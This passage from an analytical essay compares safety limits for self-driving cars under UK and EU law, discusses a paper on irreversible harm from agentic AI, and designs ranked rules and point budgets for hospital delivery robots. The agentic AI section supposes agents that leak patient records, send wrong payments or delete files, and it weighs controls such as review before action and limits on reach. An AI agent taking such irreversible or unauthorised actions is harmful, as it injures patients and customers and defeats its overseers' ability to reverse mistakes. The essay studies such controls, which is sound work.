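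These answers justify a condition that companies must meet before they expand, but they do less to justify a permanent veto. If the figures were well established and engineers had no remedy, a ban would prevent 7,000 pedestrian deaths a year but lead to 27,000 more among other road users. Koopman and Widen do not say how many additional deaths would be too many. They also leave open who counts as a stakeholder, so any group that the cars affect could ask for its own constraint.

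### Driverless cars in current law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads must be safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim is a form of positive risk balance. The first is more demanding for most vehicles, because the average driver is sometimes tired or distracted. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains that the transport secretary must consider the principles when authorising a vehicle and when assessing the fleet's performance each year.

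The UK government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). One, as National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports, is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which covers Koopman and Widen's hypothetical almost exactly. Another requires the vehicles to interact safely with emergency services, even when failing to do so would not cause a crash.

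The wording would clearly rule out a doubling of pedestrian deaths while everyone else became safer, but it is much less clear whether it would rule out a 5 per cent rise. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object to the phrase "be considerate around" vulnerable road users, which they think is weaker than the careful and competent standard. Their law firm also wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, whereas the draft says only that they should seek to minimise it.

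In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the technology trade body techUK welcomed the decision to base the draft principles on behaviours instead of numerical targets. It also asked for further guidance, and for officials to judge classes of behaviour "proportionately and in context". An official could use that flexibility to forgive a harmless breach of the Highway Code or to overlook a car that regularly delays ambulances. Guidance could help by attaching a measurable criterion to each principle, as van Lamsweerde does with soft goals.

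None of this is in force yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, but the department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament has to approve the final statement. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation of the Act.

The European Union sets an indicative death rate and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, and it also has prohibitions that apply regardless of how often deaths occur. If a danger to human life is unavoidable, the vehicle may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put its passengers' lives above those of people outside it. A fleet with a tenth of the indicative death rate would still break the rules if its software favoured passengers.

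The United Nations body whose vehicle rules Britain and the EU apply also assesses automated driving on several kinds of evidence rather than one number. It combines a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from vehicles in use. A manufacturer can use much of the same evidence in several countries, which is one reason techUK wants Britain to stay aligned with international rules. This approach relies heavily on the judgement of assessors, who need enough expertise to judge a safety case by its quality rather than its length.

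### Harm that no reserve can cover

Banks hold capital as a reserve to absorb many kinds of loss. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that operators of software agents cannot handle the worst harms the same way, with a risk budget or an insurance fund. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they call the paper preliminary.

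Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why capital works for banks, and argue that each fails for agents. First, bank losses are all in money, but an agent may leak a customer's record, send a wrong payment and break a regulation in the same session, and they see no defensible exchange rate between these. Second, a dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it arises, but an hour of a reviewer's time cannot restore a deleted file. Third, a bank can replace lost money later, but nobody can recall patient records once strangers have copied them.

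Their formula for the severity of a harmful action shows why the last point matters most:

severity = size of the harm × (1 − recoverability)

Recoverability is the chance of detecting the action in time, multiplied by the chance of then putting it right. If a hospital detects 99 per cent of wrong payments in time and can reverse 90 per cent of those, recoverability is about 0.89, and about 11 per cent of the harm remains on average. A leak of records can't be put right, so its recoverability is zero even with perfect detection. The hospital therefore has to prevent the leak, for instance by giving the agent no means of sending records outside the building.

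Nagaraj and Lee prove the stronger claim that no amount of detection or reversal can satisfy a limit on irreversible harm. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is true when a reviewer reads the logs the next morning but not when a person must approve each deletion before it happens, as in some of the pricing schemes for agents' actions. The result therefore gives operators a reason to move review before the action.

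Two of their other claims need qualification. They count limits on an agent's reach among the controls that cannot remove the worst irreversible harm, but an agent that can open only ten records can leak at most ten, and some hospitals might accept that risk. Their point about exchange rates is also too strong if it means nobody can set one. The American committee put a price on early and delayed deaths in 1980, and people could see those rates and dispute them.

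Nagaraj and Lee also warn that an attack on an agent can make harmful actions more likely, harder to reverse and wider in reach, all at once. An operator who sets charges in a risk budget by estimating the average of each factor separately and multiplying the averages will therefore set them too low. In the paper's worked example, the true average loss was 2.1 times that product. The numbers are illustrative, so a hospital could not use 2.1 as a correction factor.

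Prevention also has a drawback, because it can block useful actions. A hospital agent that cannot send anything outside the building cannot send a referral letter to a family doctor. The hospital could let it draft the letter and have a secretary send it, but this would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### A mixed design for the hospital robots

The operator of the hospital robots could build a set of limits that borrows from all of these. The original sentence, that robots must not get in the way of care, stays at the top. As with the nuclear goals, the limits below it help people apply it but do not replace it.

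**Prohibitions.** A robot never pushes against a person, never stops in a fire doorway, and always clears the way for a resuscitation team.

Under banded approvals, the approval a route change needs depends on where the route runs. In the low band, which includes the laundry and stores, the supplier may change routes freely. In the medium band, which includes wards and the dialysis unit, the ward manager must approve changes. In the high band, which includes the emergency room, intensive care and the operating theatres, a new route needs approval from a clinical safety committee and a week of trials with a member of staff walking alongside.

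In one weighted budget, the fleet may use 100 points per shift, of which at most 40 may fall on any one unit. Blocking a corridor uses 1 point per minute in the low band, 10 in the medium band and 70 in the high band, starting from the first second. The rate is five times as high while robots block every route to the same place. A delivery more than 30 minutes late uses 5 points.

The hospital initially caps its fleet at four robots and may raise the cap to ten, then twenty. Before each increase, the robots must stay within the budget for eight weeks and clear the way for a resuscitation team in all of 300 staged encounters.

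One delayed resuscitation, injury, blocked fire door or simultaneous stop of the whole fleet is enough to trigger a review. The robots stay out of the high band until the review is over. Any staff member can also request a review of something that no rule covers.

In the earlier example, Monday's laundry blockages pass under these limits, but Tuesday's 90-second delay to a resuscitation team outside intensive care fails. It counts for 105 points, which exceeds the budget, and it also breaks a prohibition. The rate of 70 was chosen by working backwards from Tuesday. People often set weights this way, starting with a case they are sure about and picking a number that gets it right. The staff should then check the rates against shifts that were not used to set them.

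The design keeps much of the information that a plain count loses, though each remedy has a gap:

| What a count loses | How the design records it | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Charges depend on place and duration | Wrong rates |
| Context | Bands and prohibitions | A corridor with a new use and an old band |
| Who bears the harm | Limit of 40 points per unit | One patient whom robots delay on several units |
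| Clustering | Fivefold rate when every route is blocked | Robots that block most routes but not all |
| Events below a threshold | Charges from the first second | Robots that slow people down without blocking them |
| Failure to act | Charges for late deliveries | Useful trips that nobody ordered |

For example, a fleet that causes five one-minute blockages on five different wards uses 50 points and passes. The same five blockages outside the dialysis unit exceed that unit's limit of 40. If all five happen at once and cut off a lift, they use 250 points. A fleet that stays in its charging bays while 30 deliveries fall due uses 150 points and fails.

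If robots clear the way in all 300 staged encounters, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that they fail to do so less than 1 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as the mileage tests for cars. At twenty drills a day, this takes fifteen working days. Because a staged emergency is less chaotic than a real one, the operator also needs the eight weeks of ordinary work. The condition for raising the cap is written down before anyone wants to raise it, so the hospital cannot repeat Nevada's unexplained jump.

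The review does not require a pattern because some patterns take too long to appear. If robots delayed a resuscitation once a year, a rule that required three such events would not trigger a review for three years.

The instruction "do not get in the way of care" is too vague for the hospital to impose fines for breaking it. The operator can attach penalties only to the prohibitions, approvals and budget, which the supplier knows in advance. The instruction instead gives the review panel grounds to change a rule or withdraw a robot after an event that nobody foresaw.

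Leniency is a more serious worry, because a panel that works with the supplier every week may come to accept its excuses. The hospital can require written reasons for each decision, include someone from outside the department that runs the robots, and bar the panel from waiving prohibitions. It can also compare points with staff complaints every month. If points fall while complaints rise, the points system has started to undermine the care it was meant to protect, and the panel should review the rates before treating the fall as an improvement.

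Each review is also likely to add a rule, and after a few years nobody may know all of them. The panel could test each proposed rule against the nuclear committee's demand that a lower level should simplify the one above. Before adding "do not stop beside the blood fridge", for example, it could ask whether moving that corridor into the high band would have the same effect. It could also drop rules that have become redundant. The new American reactor rule leaves out an older list of general design criteria and requires developers to assess the hazards of their own designs. This makes the rulebook shorter but gives the reviewer more to judge.

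### When the layers conflict

A robot might be carrying lunches along a medium-band corridor when a resuscitation team comes towards it. The only space it can reach is an unapproved alcove beside the door of intensive care. Waiting there would partly block the door for two minutes and add 140 points. Staying put would delay the team by 90 seconds and add 15 points at the ordinary corridor rate, so a robot that only minimised points would stay where it was.

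The operator therefore ranks the limits:

1. Do not push against a person.
2. Clear the way for a resuscitation team.
3. Keep out of places without approval.
4. Stay within the budget.
5. Deliver on time.

The robot enters the alcove because clearing the way takes priority over the approval requirement and the budget. The log records the 140 points, but the supplier pays no penalty for them because the robot followed the higher-priority rule. The clinical safety committee can then approve that alcove for emergencies or find a better one.

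If a visitor is standing in the alcove, the robot must not push past. To let the robot move near people, the operator has to give this rule a threshold, as in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks. For example, a robot moving at walking pace might comply as long as it stays at least half a metre away from people. If a visitor is blocking a narrow corridor, the robot may still have no permitted move, in which case a member of staff has to pull it aside by hand.

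The ranking can also produce a bad result on an ordinary afternoon. If the fleet uses up its 100 points by three o'clock, the robots return to their bays because the budget outranks deliveries, and antibiotics are delayed along with clean sheets. The hospital could have porters take over, if enough of them are on duty. It could also rank urgent medicines above the budget, with a limit of five such trips per shift to keep wards from marking every delivery as urgent.
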